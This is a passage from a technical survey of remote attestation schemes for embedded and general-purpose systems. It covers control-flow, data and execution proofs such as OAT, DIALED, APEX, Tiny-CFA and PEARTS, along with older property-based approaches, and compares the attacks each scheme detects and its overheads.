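If the sensor buffer is also critical, the engine monitors the overflowing write, and a naive engine would update its copy of the position to 90. OAT therefore tracks the bounds of each critical pointer and ignores the part of a write that falls outside them.

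Earlier defences checked whether each instruction was allowed to write to a given address, so they had to monitor every write in the program. OAT monitors only the permitted accesses to critical variables, so it needed 74% fewer added checks on average. The engine compares the values on the device and sends the verifier only the result, which keeps the report small and the values private.

The compiler marks variables that decide branches and loops. Programmers mark other important data, such as the arm's command. The compiler then adds any pointers to these variables and any variables that influence them, and repeats the search until it finds no more.

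The rule shows only that nothing changed the value between a permitted write and a read. If a forged but well-formed command reaches the program, a permitted instruction stores it and the check still passes.

### Logging inputs and re-executing the operation

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik (2021), in *DIALED*, object that OAT relies on the same programmers who introduced the bugs to mark the right variables. Their scheme doesn't require programmers to mark variables. The prover logs every input to the operation, and the verifier reruns the operation with those inputs.

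DIALED defines an operation's inputs as its arguments and any values it reads from memory outside its own part of the stack, including sensor registers, network buffers and global variables. It leaves out local variables because the verifier can recompute them.

At the start of the operation, added instructions save the stack pointer and the eight registers that can hold arguments. At every later read, they check the address against the stack's limits and log the value if the address lies outside them. They also log branch destinations, and further checks stop the program if it tries to overwrite a log entry. APEX, an architecture for proving execution on microcontrollers, guarantees that the modified code ran in full and produced the log.

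De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medicine pump, which works roughly like this:

```
settings[0..7] = defaults      give a dose of 5
set = 1                        1 switches the pump on, 0 does nothing

inject(new_setting, index):
    settings[index] = new_setting
    dose = dose calculated from settings
    if dose < 10:
        output = set
        wait in proportion to dose
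    output = 0
```

Suppose that `set` comes directly after the array in memory and that an attacker calls `inject(0, 8)`. The array ends at index 7, so the program writes the 0 into `set`. It then calculates the default dose of 5, passes the safety check, sends 0 to the output, and waits as long as a real injection would take. The patient receives nothing, but the path is the same as for a successful injection. The input log, leaving out the saved stack pointer and unused registers, contains this:

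```
0, 8                           the arguments
eight default values           read from settings
0                              read from set
```

The verifier starts its own copy of the operation with the arguments 0 and 8. The first write lands one place beyond the array and sets `set` to 0 in the verifier's copy as well. The eight logged settings give a dose of 5, and the branch at the safety check matches the path log. The program then reads 0 from `set`, which matches the input log, and sends it to the output.

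The replay matches the logs, because the same code with the same inputs reproduces the same corruption. To recognise the attack, the verifier has to detect that the write exceeded the array's bounds, or check the output against a rule that it should be 1 during an injection. The SABRE work found that array bounds are hard to recover from a binary alone. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say that the verifier can detect all data-only attacks by emulating the operation. Their logs contain the information for this, but their evaluation covers the overhead on the device and does not include a working verifier.

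If the attacker had overwritten `set` earlier, through another function, the arguments would look harmless. The log would still show that 0 was read from `set`, so the verifier could detect the attack if it knew the correct value.

Hardware can also do the recording. LiteHAX, by Dessouky, Abera and colleagues (2018), is a monitor for a RISC-V chip that continuously tracks a program's memory accesses and jumps and reports them to the verifier, so no one has to mark variables. Dessouky and colleagues describe its performance and area overhead as minimal, but the comparison with the MSP430 in the previous section showed that the area is not minimal on a very small chip. The hardware that DIALED needs adds 16% to the MSP430's lookup tables and 6% to its registers.

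### Attesting data that drones exchange

DIAT deals with devices that have to trust one another's data. In its example, three drones search an area in formation. One meets an obstacle and needs its neighbour's position before it can swerve. No central verifier is available, so each drone must act as both prover and verifier.

The drone's software consists of isolated modules that communicate only through a message service. When another drone requests a position and flags it as sensitive, a trusted monitor follows the messages to find which modules contribute to the answer. It switches on path recording for those modules and discards any buffered messages, so the modules must produce their data again while their paths are recorded. The drone signs the position together with the path report. Nobody has to mark variables, because the monitor identifies the relevant modules in flight.

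To keep the report short, DIAT lists each distinct jump once, with a count. Producing a GPS position involved 22,249 recorded jumps, but only 173 were distinct, so the report shrank from 178 KB to 2.8 KB. The receiving drone checks that every listed jump is in the module's control-flow graph and that the loop counts are reasonable.

The list does not record the order of the jumps, and Sha and colleagues warn that this could hide a malicious sequence. For example, if a program calls the same function from two places and an attacker swaps the two return addresses, the counts stay the same.

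DIAT (data integrity attestation) gives indirect evidence about data. It shows which modules produced a value and that those modules took permitted jumps. If an attacker changes a coordinate inside one of them without affecting the module's control flow, the report still looks normal. Abera and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, saying that nobody knew a general way to detect them.

### Recording a whole mission

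OAT and DIALED attest short operations, but an autonomous drone may fly for an hour without receiving a command. In *ARI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the ArduCopter flight software generates more than 3.1 million control-flow events per second. Recording them all with existing methods increased the run time by 522%, enough to stop the drone from flying.

ARI divides the software into compartments and records the full path only inside the critical ones, such as the controller that keeps the drone level. Elsewhere it records only transfers between compartments and the time of each. Added instructions restrict the addresses that each compartment can write or jump to. Without this isolation, an attacker could take over an unrecorded compartment and alter the data of a recorded one.

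For critical variables, ARI adapts OAT's comparison of values. It can also log the values for the verifier to check against the range expected for the mission.

The timestamps reveal attacks that path and value checks are not designed to catch. In one test, Wang and colleagues simulated the jamming of three of every four GPS messages. When a minor task had no new message to process, it finished early, so the task that steers the drone started early too. This irregular timing can destabilise a drone. The recorded start times of the steering task showed the irregularity, with a run-time overhead of 7.43%.

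Developers write a policy that specifies the compartments, the critical variables and the level of detail. In a study with 21 developers, 93.7% of the first policies they submitted detected the intended attack. But the participants knew which attacks to detect, which is easier than having to guess what an attacker will try.

### Log sizes and run-time costs

| Scheme | Who chooses what to cover | Size of the evidence | Measured cost |
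|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | The compiler, plus marks by programmers | 10–913 bytes per operation | Operations take 1.3–4.5% longer |
| DIALED | Nobody, since it logs every input | Slightly more than a path log | 1–20% more code and run time than path logging alone |
| DIAT | The device that requests the data | 2.8 KB for a GPS position | 835 ms to produce the report, 849 ms to check it |
| ARI, on ArduCopter | Developers, through a policy | 0.03–0.65 GB per hour of flight, against 1.16 GB for all control flow | 6.7–17.2% more run time |

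OAT's low overhead reflects the programs that Sun and colleagues tested. Their operations lasted 2.5 to 10 seconds and produced about 20 to 630 recorded events per second. Each switch into the secure world and back took 45 microseconds, so a program with an event rate similar to ArduCopter's would slow down enormously.

DIAT's times add up to almost 1.7 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 17 metres before its neighbour had finished checking its position. The prover spent most of its time hashing the jumps, which Abera and colleagues expect special hardware to speed up. The savings depend on the data requested. Only one of 13 running modules contributed to the GPS position, but 12 of 13 contributed to the battery status. The prototype's processor also lacked the hardware to isolate modules, which the scheme needs to be secure.

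Wang and colleagues tested ARI on a real drone and found that all 22 of ArduCopter's real-time tasks stayed within their time limits on average, though occasional runs could have exceeded them. The verifier needed up to 10.37 minutes to check an hour of flight, and it often receives the log only after landing.

*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this delay by moving part of the verification onto the vehicle. ARTO checks the path in segments and records which segments it has already approved. The remote verifier still performs the more thorough check, which accounts for how execution reached each point. For critical variables, ARTO checks both the value read and the address it came from.

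### Attacks and programs outside the coverage

In the medicine pump, `set` does not control any branch, so OAT's compiler would not mark it automatically. The attack goes undetected unless a programmer marks `set` or something that depends on it. According to Sun and colleagues, OAT can detect data-oriented programming without manual marks because such attacks target variables that control branches. Automatic marking doesn't help with an attack that changes a single output value. ARI's policies can leave the same gap.

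False sensor readings are a problem for all of these schemes. OAT can detect an oversized reading that overwrites the arm's command, but not a false reading of normal length. DIALED logs whatever number the sensor supplied. DIAT assumes that sensor readings are true, so it does not cover faked GPS signals. ARI's records may show that a reading is inconsistent with the rest of the flight, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot confirm an attack on a sensor.

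Input logging also becomes impractical when a program reads a lot of data. DIALED is meant for chips that can address about 64 KB of memory, and one uncompressed greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 300 KB. Under DIALED's definition, the weights of a machine learning model would also be inputs, because they lie outside the stack. Larger processors have room for longer logs, but the verifier then has to repeat more of the prover's work. If several threads share data, the verifier would also need the order in which they accessed it. DIALED doesn't need to log this order because its chips have a single core and APEX prevents anything else from changing the operation's data while the operation runs.

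## Proofs of execution on microcontrollers

APEX, the architecture DIALED relies on, produces a proof of execution, which is signed evidence that a given piece of code ran from start to finish and produced a given output. It extends VRASED, an earlier attestation design. Both target chips like the MSP430, which have 4 to 16 KB of data memory and usually no operating system to keep programs out of each other's memory.

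### Hybrid attestation in VRASED

Low-end microcontrollers such as the MSP430 are too cheap to justify a dedicated security module. The cheapest Trusted Platform Module, a separate chip that protects attestation keys, costs about ten times as much as an MSP430, according to *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*. Software alone cannot keep a key secret, because malware on the same chip could read it. In hybrid attestation, trusted software computes the report, and a small circuit protects the key and the memory that this software uses.

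*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) presented VRASED as the first attestation design with a formally verified implementation. Its trusted software runs when a request arrives and sits in read-only memory next to a secret key *K*, which the verifier also holds.

1. It reads the verifier's challenge *c* from a fixed location.
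2. It derives a one-time key *k* from *K* and *c*.
3. It computes *h* = HMAC(*k*, *AR*), where *AR* is the memory to be attested. HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key.
4. It writes *h* to memory and hands control back to the ordinary software, which sends it to the verifier.

The verifier repeats the computation over the memory contents it expects and compares the results.

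The circuit takes no part in this computation. It monitors seven signals from the processor, including the address of the current instruction (the program counter, PC), the address of any memory access, and whether an interrupt is under way. If the signals break a rule, the circuit resets the chip before the next instruction. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. Three of them, slightly simplified, are:

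```
always:  PC outside the trusted code, and a read from the key's address  →  reset
always:  PC inside the trusted code, and an interrupt                    →  reset
always:  PC outside now, and inside in the next step
                               →  next PC is the first instruction, or reset
```

The first rule keeps the key from all other software. Without the second, malware could interrupt the computation to read traces of the key in the registers, or move itself to memory that had already been hashed. The third stops an attacker from jumping into the middle of the trusted code and misusing a fragment of it. Similar rules cover direct memory access, which lets other components read and write memory without the processor.

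Attesting 4 KB takes 0.45 seconds at 8 MHz. The device can do nothing else during that time, and ordinary software has to disable interrupts first because any interrupt would reset it.

### What the computer checked

A model checker is a program that tests a design against a rule in every state the design can reach. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues automatically translated the circuit's source code into the model checker's language and checked it against all ten rules in 0.28 seconds. For the software, they used an HMAC function from HACL*, a cryptographic library with its own machine-checked proofs. They then used a theorem prover to show that the separate properties together imply that *h* reflects the attested memory as it was when the computation began. Finally, they used a conventional cryptographic argument to show that anyone who could forge a report could also forge an HMAC.

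The proofs assume that the processor follows its specification and that the compiler translates the verified C code faithfully, because no verified compiler existed for this chip. They also rely on the researchers' conversion, done by hand, of the library's guarantee from one formal language into another. The proofs don't cover physical attacks.

Even so, the exercise revealed a flaw in SMART, the first hybrid design. SMART relied on interrupts being off as soon as the software disabled them. On a real chip there is a short delay, and an interrupt during that delay could have exposed the key.

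### The gap between measurement and use

A VRASED report describes memory at the time of the request. If malware overwrites part of an approved program and restores the original bytes twenty minutes later, a report requested the next day will correctly show the approved program, even though the device ran malicious code for those twenty minutes. ATRIUM addresses this time-of-check to time-of-use problem for attackers who swap the memory itself, but the attack described here needs only software.

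*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) closes this gap with RATA, another small verified circuit. Whenever the processor or a direct memory access writes to the attested region, RATA reads the time from a clock and stores it in a fixed location inside that region. The HMAC therefore covers the time of the latest modification along with the code. In the example, Wednesday's report would contain the approved program and a modification time of Tuesday 14:20. The last authorised change was on Monday, so the verifier rejects the report.

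RATA's attested region has to be limited to memory that rarely changes, or normal runs would keep updating the recorded modification time. RATA also shows only that the code stayed the same. The program may never have run, and a temperature reading sent with the report may have come from another program on the device.

### A one-bit flag in APEX

SMART tried to prove execution by attesting the code and then jumping to its first instruction, which shows at most that the code started. In *APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020), the device runs the code first and attests it afterwards. A new circuit keeps a one-bit flag, EXEC, which records whether the run was clean. Software cannot write to the flag because the hardware has no wires for doing so.

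1. The verifier sends a challenge and the boundaries of two memory regions. The executable region holds the code, and the output region will hold its result. The request can include the code itself.
2. Ordinary, untrusted software on the device copies the code into place and stores the challenge and boundaries in a reserved settings area. It then jumps to the code's first instruction, and the circuit sets EXEC to 1.
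3. The code runs to its last instruction and writes its result to the output region.
4. VRASED's trusted software computes an HMAC over the executable region, the output region, the settings and EXEC.
5. The verifier computes the same HMAC from the code it asked for, the output it received and an EXEC value of 1. If the two match, it accepts the output.

Any of the following events sets EXEC back to 0, and only a fresh start from the first instruction can raise it again.

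| Event | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Execution enters the region anywhere except at the first instruction | Skip a check at the start |
| Execution leaves before the last instruction | Stop early, or take a detour through other code |
| An interrupt occurs during the run | Change intermediate values, or resume at a different instruction |
| Anything writes to the executable region | Run other code, then put the approved code back before the HMAC |
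| Anything except the running code writes to the output region | Replace the result |
| Direct memory access is active during the run | Change data without using the processor |
| Anything writes to the settings, including the challenge | Present an old run as the answer to a new challenge |
| The chip resets | Carry a flag over from an unfinished run |

The flag can be set to 1 at the start of the run, rather than at the end, because an incomplete run resets it to 0 before the HMAC begins. The trusted software that computes the HMAC lies outside the executable region, so the processor must leave that region to reach it. Leaving from any instruction other than the last, which means the run was incomplete, clears the flag.

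One of the paper's examples is a fire sensor that reports to a fire department. The table shows two runs in a room that has reached 80 °C.

| Honest run | EXEC | Interrupted run | EXEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge and boundaries stored | 0 | Challenge and boundaries stored | 0 |
| First instruction | 1 | First instruction | 1 |
| Sensor read: 80 | 1 | Sensor read: 80 | 1 |
| – | 1 | Interrupt: malware changes the stored 80 to 24 | 0 |
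| 80 written to the output region | 1 | 24 written to the output region | 0 |
| Last instruction | 1 | Last instruction | 0 |
| HMAC computed | 1 | HMAC computed | 0 |

In the interrupted run, the device sends the value 24 with an HMAC that covers a flag of 0. The verifier computes its HMAC with a flag of 1, so the two HMACs don't match. The malware could run the code again without interrupting it, but then the device would report 80. The fire department learns only that the proof failed, and a harmless timer interrupt would also have made it fail.

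Malware can fill the output region before the run, while the flag is still 0. If the code then takes a path that writes no result, the malware's data would come with a valid proof. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues recommend that the code clear the region first if any of its paths doesn't overwrite all of it.

They describe the result as a sensor that "can not lie". This is true in the sense that software on the device can't fake a reading. The instructions specify which hardware port to read, so a valid proof means that the value came from that port. But someone could still manipulate the reading physically, for example by holding a lighter under the sensor.

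### What APEX costs

| Design | Registers | Lookup tables | Reserved RAM | Rules checked | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openMSP430 alone | 691 | 1,904 | 0 | – | – |
| With VRASED | 721 | 1,964 | 2,332 bytes | 10 | 0.4 s |
| With VRASED and APEX | 735 | 2,206 | 2,341 bytes | 20 | 183.6 s |

These figures come from the APEX paper. The VRASED paper uses a slightly smaller version of the core as its baseline and reports larger increases, of 37 registers and 122 lookup tables. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give APEX's overhead as 2% and 12%, measured against a chip that already has VRASED. Compared with the bare chip, VRASED and APEX together add 44 registers and 302 lookup tables, which accounts for the 6% and 16% overhead of DIALED's hardware.

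The circuit runs beside the processor and does not slow the program down. Computing the HMAC takes up to 0.9 seconds if the two regions fill 8 KB.

Checking time rose more than 400-fold because the region boundaries and the flag are new variables, and each one multiplies the number of states to explore. Three minutes is still practical, but the growth helps explain why the proofs cover a small monitor and assume that the processor works correctly.

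APEX also restricts what the code can do. The code must have a single exit, which a simple rewrite can provide, and must include any library functions it uses, because a call to code outside the region clears the flag. Self-modifying code cannot produce a proof.

### Control-flow attestation from instrumentation alone

APEX assumes that the code has no exploitable bugs. Suppose the whole `auth` program is in the executable region and an overflow in N3 sends execution to N2. The processor never leaves the region, no interrupt occurs, and the program finishes at its last instruction. EXEC therefore stays at 1, and the verifier receives a valid proof even though an unauthorised user reached the privileged routine.

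Tiny-CFA detects this without additional hardware. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues instrument the program to log the destination of every jump, call and return in the output region. The ordinary output fills the region from the bottom and the log fills it from the top, and APEX then authenticates both.

The program under attack writes its own log, so once hijacked it could try to alter earlier entries. C-FLAT avoids this problem by storing its measurements in TrustZone's secure world, which these microcontrollers lack. Tiny-CFA uses several measures to ensure that a hijacked program can add entries but never change old ones.

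- One processor register holds the position of the next log entry, and no other instruction in the program may use that register.
- After each write to an address that the program computed as it ran, added instructions check whether the write hit the log. If so, the program halts. Because the check follows the write, an attacker who jumps directly to the write instruction still runs into it.
- The program also halts if the log outgrows the output region. Otherwise an attacker could keep jumping until the register wrapped around and new entries replaced the old ones.
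- The program checks the register's starting value but does not set it, leaving that to the software that calls it. If the program contained an instruction to set the register, an attacker could jump back to that instruction and start the log afresh.

A halted program never reaches its last instruction, so it cannot produce a valid proof. A jump out of the region clears the flag, and a jump within it appears in the log.

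Since Tiny-CFA needs only APEX's circuit, it adds 5.4 times fewer lookup tables and 50 times fewer registers than LiteHAX. Its main limit is memory, because the whole log must fit in the output region. The 54,600-byte log of the syringe pump program in the SpecCFA tests would not fit on a chip with 16 KB of data memory. The program cannot pause to send part of the log, because leaving its code region clears the flag. ACFA later solved this by sending the log in pieces.

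### Interrupts and real-time work

A second function on the fire sensor sounds the alarm by switching a buzzer on, waiting two seconds and switching it off. With APEX, the device must ignore every interrupt for those two seconds or the proof becomes invalid. That is acceptable for a simple sensor, but not for a device that runs several tasks with deadlines. Such devices often use a real-time operating system, which relies on a timer interrupt to switch between tasks. If the timer fires 1,000 times per second, running the alarm function would block 2,000 interrupts.

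The APEX paper suggests allowing interrupts if the code that handles them is also attested and cannot change during the run. ASAP, a 2022 extension, lets the program whose execution is being proved handle its own interrupts but still forbids all others. ISC-FLAT, a scheme for control-flow attestation, permits outside interrupts but blocks access to critical resources while their handlers run, which interferes with an operating system that needs to manage those resources.

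Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, drop the ban on interrupts and record them instead. Their scheme, PEARTS, runs on an existing Arm Cortex-M33 chip with unmodified FreeRTOS, a widely used real-time operating system. FreeRTOS typically gives all tasks the same access rights as itself, so any task could tamper with another. PEARTS uses TrustZone to detect such tampering.

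1. Trusted code in the secure world hashes the program to be proven, reserves a timer that other software cannot touch, and starts the program in the normal world.
2. When an interrupt arrives, the trusted code takes control first. It saves the program's registers and return address, and marks the program's memory and the peripherals it is using as secure. Then it lets the operating system handle the interrupt.
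3. If other software touches the protected memory or peripherals, the chip raises a fault. The trusted code logs the access and then allows it, because the other task may be urgent.
4. When the operating system hands control back, the trusted code resumes the program at the saved address and logs how long the interruption lasted.
5. At the end, the trusted code signs the program's hash, the challenge, the output and both logs.

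The verifier accepts the output if the signature is valid, the log records no interference, and every delay meets the program's timing requirements, which the verifier must know. If a task asks to sleep for ten seconds but wakes after two, a peripheral may not be ready. The verifier can detect the early wake-up from the log, even if a compromised operating system caused it.

Running the program inside the secure world would be simpler, but it would limit the device to programs installed there in advance, and a bug in any of them could endanger the root of trust.

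Joia Neto and colleagues tested eight small programs at 110 MHz:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay to an interrupt that arrives during the proven program | At most 119 cycles, about 1 microsecond |
| Added run time, proven program, timer at 1 kHz | 10.6–19.8% |
| The same with eight other tasks | 11.6–26.8% |
| Added run time of another task while a proof is active | 10.5–16.1% |
| Log size, interrupts at 2–8 kHz | 84–244 bytes |
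| Trusted code | 569 lines |

Interrupts account for little of the added run time. Entering and leaving one takes about 200 cycles, and the timer fires every 110,000 cycles, so they add about 0.2%. Raising the interrupt rate from 1 to 8 kHz added less than one percentage point. Most of the overhead probably comes from the steps at the start and end, which together take 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds and would be a smaller share of a longer program's run time. A longer program would also produce a longer log, and Joia Neto and colleagues suggest sending it in parts or having the device check the delays itself and report only yes or no.

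PEARTS gives up some assurance in return. Its security argument is a prose analysis of each possible attack, with no machine-checked proof like those for VRASED and APEX. As with APEX, malware can't forge a proof of execution but can always invalidate one, in this case by accessing the program's memory.

### What a path log adds to a proof of execution

| What happened on the device | Static report (VRASED) | Proof of execution (APEX) | Proof with path log (Tiny-CFA) |
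|---|---|---|---|
| The approved code was in memory but never ran | Valid | No valid proof | No valid proof |
| Malware interrupted the run and changed a value | Valid | No valid proof | No valid proof |
| An overflow sent a return to the wrong block within the region | Valid | Valid | The log shows the wrong jump |
| An overflow changed a variable but not the path | Valid | Valid | The log looks normal |

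A proof of execution rules out interference from outside the program but doesn't show what an attacker did through the program's own bugs, which a path log records. PEARTS and APEX both have this limit, and Joia Neto and colleagues recommend combining PEARTS with control-flow attestation or control-flow integrity if the program may be vulnerable. The case in the last row requires the kind of input log that DIALED adds.

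To check a proof of execution, the verifier needs only the expected code and one HMAC, as for a static report. With a path log, it must also decide whether the path was acceptable, which is harder. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues prefer that the verifier look for bugs before it sends the code, by testing, static analysis or formal verification. That is realistic for a routine that reads one sensor, but it gets much harder as the program grows.

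## Attesting properties through a trusted language runtime

In an older line of research, trusted software on the prover checks a program's behaviour, so the verifier doesn't have to. The verifier specifies a property, such as a program never sending messages under a false address, and the trusted software supplies signed evidence that the property holds. Most of this work dates from 2004 to 2011 and concerns PCs and servers.

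### The trouble with approving hashes

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that users may install any subset of a program's patches. Twenty optional patches allow 2^20 combinations, or about a million binaries, each with its own hash. A server can't keep a complete list of approved hashes, so attestation may lead users to put off a security patch because the patched version isn't on the list yet.

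In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble worry more about competition and privacy. A company that checks hashes will probably approve only a few popular configurations, which could shut out Linux even where it is just as secure. An attestation report also gives a potential attacker an exact inventory of the machine's software. With sealing, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) releases encrypted data only to a machine in a specified configuration, so owners may be unable to open their own files after an update.

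Both papers also object that a verifier with only a hash has to rely on the vendor's reputation to judge how the software will behave.

### Semantic attestation on a Java virtual machine

Haldar and colleagues attest programs that run on a language virtual machine, such as Java's, which executes portable bytecode. The usual chain of hashes covers the operating system, the virtual machine and its standard libraries. It includes the libraries because an attacker could otherwise replace Java's security manager with a weaker one. The virtual machine then examines the application and reports what it finds, so the application needs no approved hash.

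Bytecode suits this purpose because it keeps the program's classes and types, most of which disappear when a compiler produces native code. The virtual machine also controls every step of the program's execution. It can therefore attest several kinds of property:

- how the program's classes are built, for example that its networking class inherits from one that cannot open arbitrary connections
- the program's state at a chosen point, or facts about its input
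- the result of any analysis that the verifier sends over as code, within limits set by the host
- features of the machine, such as the accuracy of its arithmetic

Their main prototype monitors a simplified version of the Gnutella file-sharing network. Gnutella clients announce their addresses in "pong" messages and answer searches with "query hits". Other clients accept both without checking them, so an attacker can flood the network with false answers that all point to one victim.

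1. The verifier sends the client's machine a protocol watcher, a small piece of bytecode that contains the policy.
2. The modified virtual machine passes every outgoing message to the watcher.
3. For a pong, the watcher compares the address in the message with the client's real one. For a query hit, it checks that the file exists.
4. The attestation service reports the result to the verifier.

The same watcher works with any client that uses the protocol. It detects a false address caused by a hijacked jump, a dishonest developer or a corrupted variable, whereas a path log may look normal in the last two cases. But it detects only what its policy covers, so a client could pass the check by creating an empty file under the requested name.

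Five thousand message exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with and without the watcher. That is about 2 milliseconds per exchange, most of it network delay, so a check could add tens of microseconds without noticeably changing the total. The test provides little evidence about the overhead of heavier checks, or of checking programs that communicate less.

The other prototype serves GIMPS, a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. The server sends each volunteer's machine a test of its speed and floating-point accuracy, and assigns work based on the result. The signed result shows that the machine can calculate accurately, but not that it did so on any particular task. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so in both prototypes the chain of certificates started at the operating system. An attacker who controlled the operating system could have forged everything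 above it.

### Certified configurations

Sadeghi and Stüble rely on a third-party certifier instead of a runtime. The certifier examines a configuration, decides that it has some property, such as strict isolation between processes, and signs a certificate linking the configuration to the property. In the simplest version, which requires a TPM with new functions, the TPM compares the certified configuration with the one it measured at boot. If they match, it signs the name of the property and the verifier's nonce. The verifier learns that the machine isolates its processes but not which operating system it runs.

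Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, worked out a full protocol that hides the configuration with a zero-knowledge proof. It depends on two equations:

```
Certificate (A, e, v):   Z = A^e · R0^cs · R1^ps · S^v   (mod n)
Commitment C:            C = g^cs · h^r                  (mod p)
```

Here *cs* is the configuration and *ps* the property, both encoded as numbers. The certifier's public key consists of *Z*, *R0*, *R1*, *S* and *n*, while *g*, *h* and *p* are public constants. The random number *r* prevents anyone from working out *cs* from *C*.

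1. The TPM computes *C* from the measured configuration and signs it with the verifier's nonce.
2. The host, meaning the rest of the machine, masks the certificate with a random number so that nobody can recognise it from an earlier session.
3. The host proves that it knows a value of *cs* that satisfies both equations, without revealing it.
4. The verifier checks the TPM's signature and the proof.

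The proof must use the same *cs* in both equations. Otherwise a machine with an insecure configuration could present a certificate that belongs to a secure one.

If a certified configuration turns out to have a flaw, the verifier needs to exclude it, again without learning which configuration the host has. The host picks a secret random number β and computes a value for each revoked configuration *cs_j*:

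*D_j* = *g*^(β(*cs_j* − *cs*))

If the host's configuration is on the list, the exponent is zero and *D_j* equals 1, which the verifier will notice. Further zero-knowledge proofs show that the host computed the values correctly. The amount of computation grows with the length of the list.

The two sides can conveniently negotiate this list without the certifier, but a verifier could put every known Linux configuration on it and bring back the discrimination the scheme was meant to prevent. The host's only defence is to refuse the list, and it may then lose access to the service.

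The harder problem is deciding which configurations deserve a certificate. Sadeghi and Stüble leave this out of scope and consider it difficult, if not impossible, to derive a configuration's properties automatically. Chen and colleagues expect certifiers to be liable for deliberate misconduct but not for weaknesses they overlooked. If a certified configuration contained the `auth` program, its certificate would remain valid until somebody found the overflow in N3 and revoked the certificate. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Sadeghi, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) later removed the certifier from the protocol, but somebody still has to decide which configurations are acceptable.

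Like any static measurement, *cs* describes the machine at boot and gives no information about how the code runs afterwards. The scheme addresses the complaints about updates, privacy and competition, but it requires trusting the certifier, instead of the vendor, about how the code behaves.

### Linking code to its inputs and outputs in BIND

*BIND*, by Shi, Perrig and Van Doorn, attests a short piece of critical code each time it runs and attaches the evidence to the data the code produces. It runs in a secure kernel, a small layer with more privileges than the operating system.

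1. When the critical code starts, it calls BIND and gives the addresses of its input data.
2. BIND checks the signature on that input.
3. It hashes the code and the input addresses, and then blocks the operating system and other devices from changing the code's memory.
4. The code runs. If an interrupt occurs, BIND saves the processor's state and later checks that the operating system has restored it correctly.
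5. At the end, the TPM signs the output together with the hash.

The result resembles a proof of execution from APEX, which appeared fifteen years later for much smaller chips. Unlike APEX, BIND tolerates interrupts and checks where the input came from.

That check lets one signature cover a whole chain of processing. Suppose machine A sends data to B, which processes it and sends the result to C. BIND on machine B accepts the data only if A's signature is valid, and BIND on machine C checks B's signature in the same way. Whoever receives C's output needs to verify only C's signature, however long the chain is.

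BIND does not protect against bugs in the critical code. Shi and colleagues note that hashing the code again at the end would not help, because an attacker could restore the original bytes first. They argue that short code has fewer bugs and that the signature check keeps out most malicious input. The argument about signatures is reasonable for data that other attested code produced, but the application has to check data from a user, a file or a sensor some other way. If an attacker takes over B through a bug, B's output still carries a valid signature, and so does everything computed from it.

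BIND also keeps the list of approved hashes, though a shorter one. For each application, an authority certifies the hashes of the critical code, so an update elsewhere in the program doesn't affect the list.

### Checking invariants in ReDAS

ReDAS looks for signs of corruption in ordinary C programs on Linux, which run without a language virtual machine. Kil's 2008 dissertation, *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems*, describes how a Linux kernel module checks a program's memory against two sets of rules.

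Structural rules follow from how compilers lay out programs. For example, every return address on the stack must point to the instruction after a call, and the bookkeeping data between heap blocks must be intact. An analysis tool extracts the program-specific details from the source code and the binary.

Data invariants are rules about global variables, such as "*x* is always 3" or "*x* equals *y*". The tool Daikon learns them from many uncompromised runs. For one small web server, Kil wrote 70 training scenarios and varied their settings to produce 13,000 sessions. Inadequate training would produce false rules, which would cause false alarms.

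ReDAS checks the stack and global variables whenever the program makes a system call (a request to the kernel), and the heap whenever the program allocates or frees memory. If a rule fails, ReDAS adds the violation to a list and updates a TPM register with the list's hash. Software can add to this register but can't reset it without a reboot. An attacker who later takes over the kernel therefore can't erase the record unnoticed, because the list would no longer match the register. The verifier receives the list and the signed register value. An empty list means ReDAS found no violations.

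Kil tested ReDAS on nine real programs with known flaws, including several web servers and a download tool. ReDAS detected all ten attacks. Five broke the rule on return addresses, one produced an impossible sequence of function calls, and three damaged the heap's bookkeeping data. Only one broke a data invariant, and Kil had to write that attack because none of the available exploits broke one. The evidence for structural rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence for data invariants.

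ReDAS raised no false alarms in testing, although the test inputs for two of the programs largely overlapped with the training inputs. It reduced performance by 8% on average across the five programs that Kil could benchmark. This is far below BLAST's 67%, but the comparison favors ReDAS because several of its test programs were network servers, while BLAST's benchmarks compute constantly.

ReDAS keeps its overhead low by checking only at system calls, so an attacker who repairs the damage before the next call escapes detection. Its data invariants also allow some malicious changes. If the global variable `auth` was always 0 or 1 during training, ReDAS accepts either value and does not detect an attacker changing it from 0 to 1.

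### Statements and proofs in Nexus

Nexus is an experimental operating system that can combine several kinds of evidence in one decision. In *Logical Attestation*, Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011) distinguish three reasons to trust a program: somebody vouches for its hash, an analysis shows what it can do, or another program has rewritten it to make it safe, for instance by adding runtime checks. Nexus expresses all three as labels of the form "P says S", where P is an identifiable source, such as a process, and S is a statement in formal logic.

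Suppose process 12 wants to read a confidential file, and the file's owner requires that its contents never reach the disk or the network. A company could certify the hash of the program that process 12 runs. Alternatively, an analysis program called IPCAnalyzer, running as process 30, can trace which processes are able to exchange messages with one another. It then issues labels like these, slightly simplified:

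```
process 30 says: no path from process 12 to the file system
process 30 says: no path from process 12 to the name server
```

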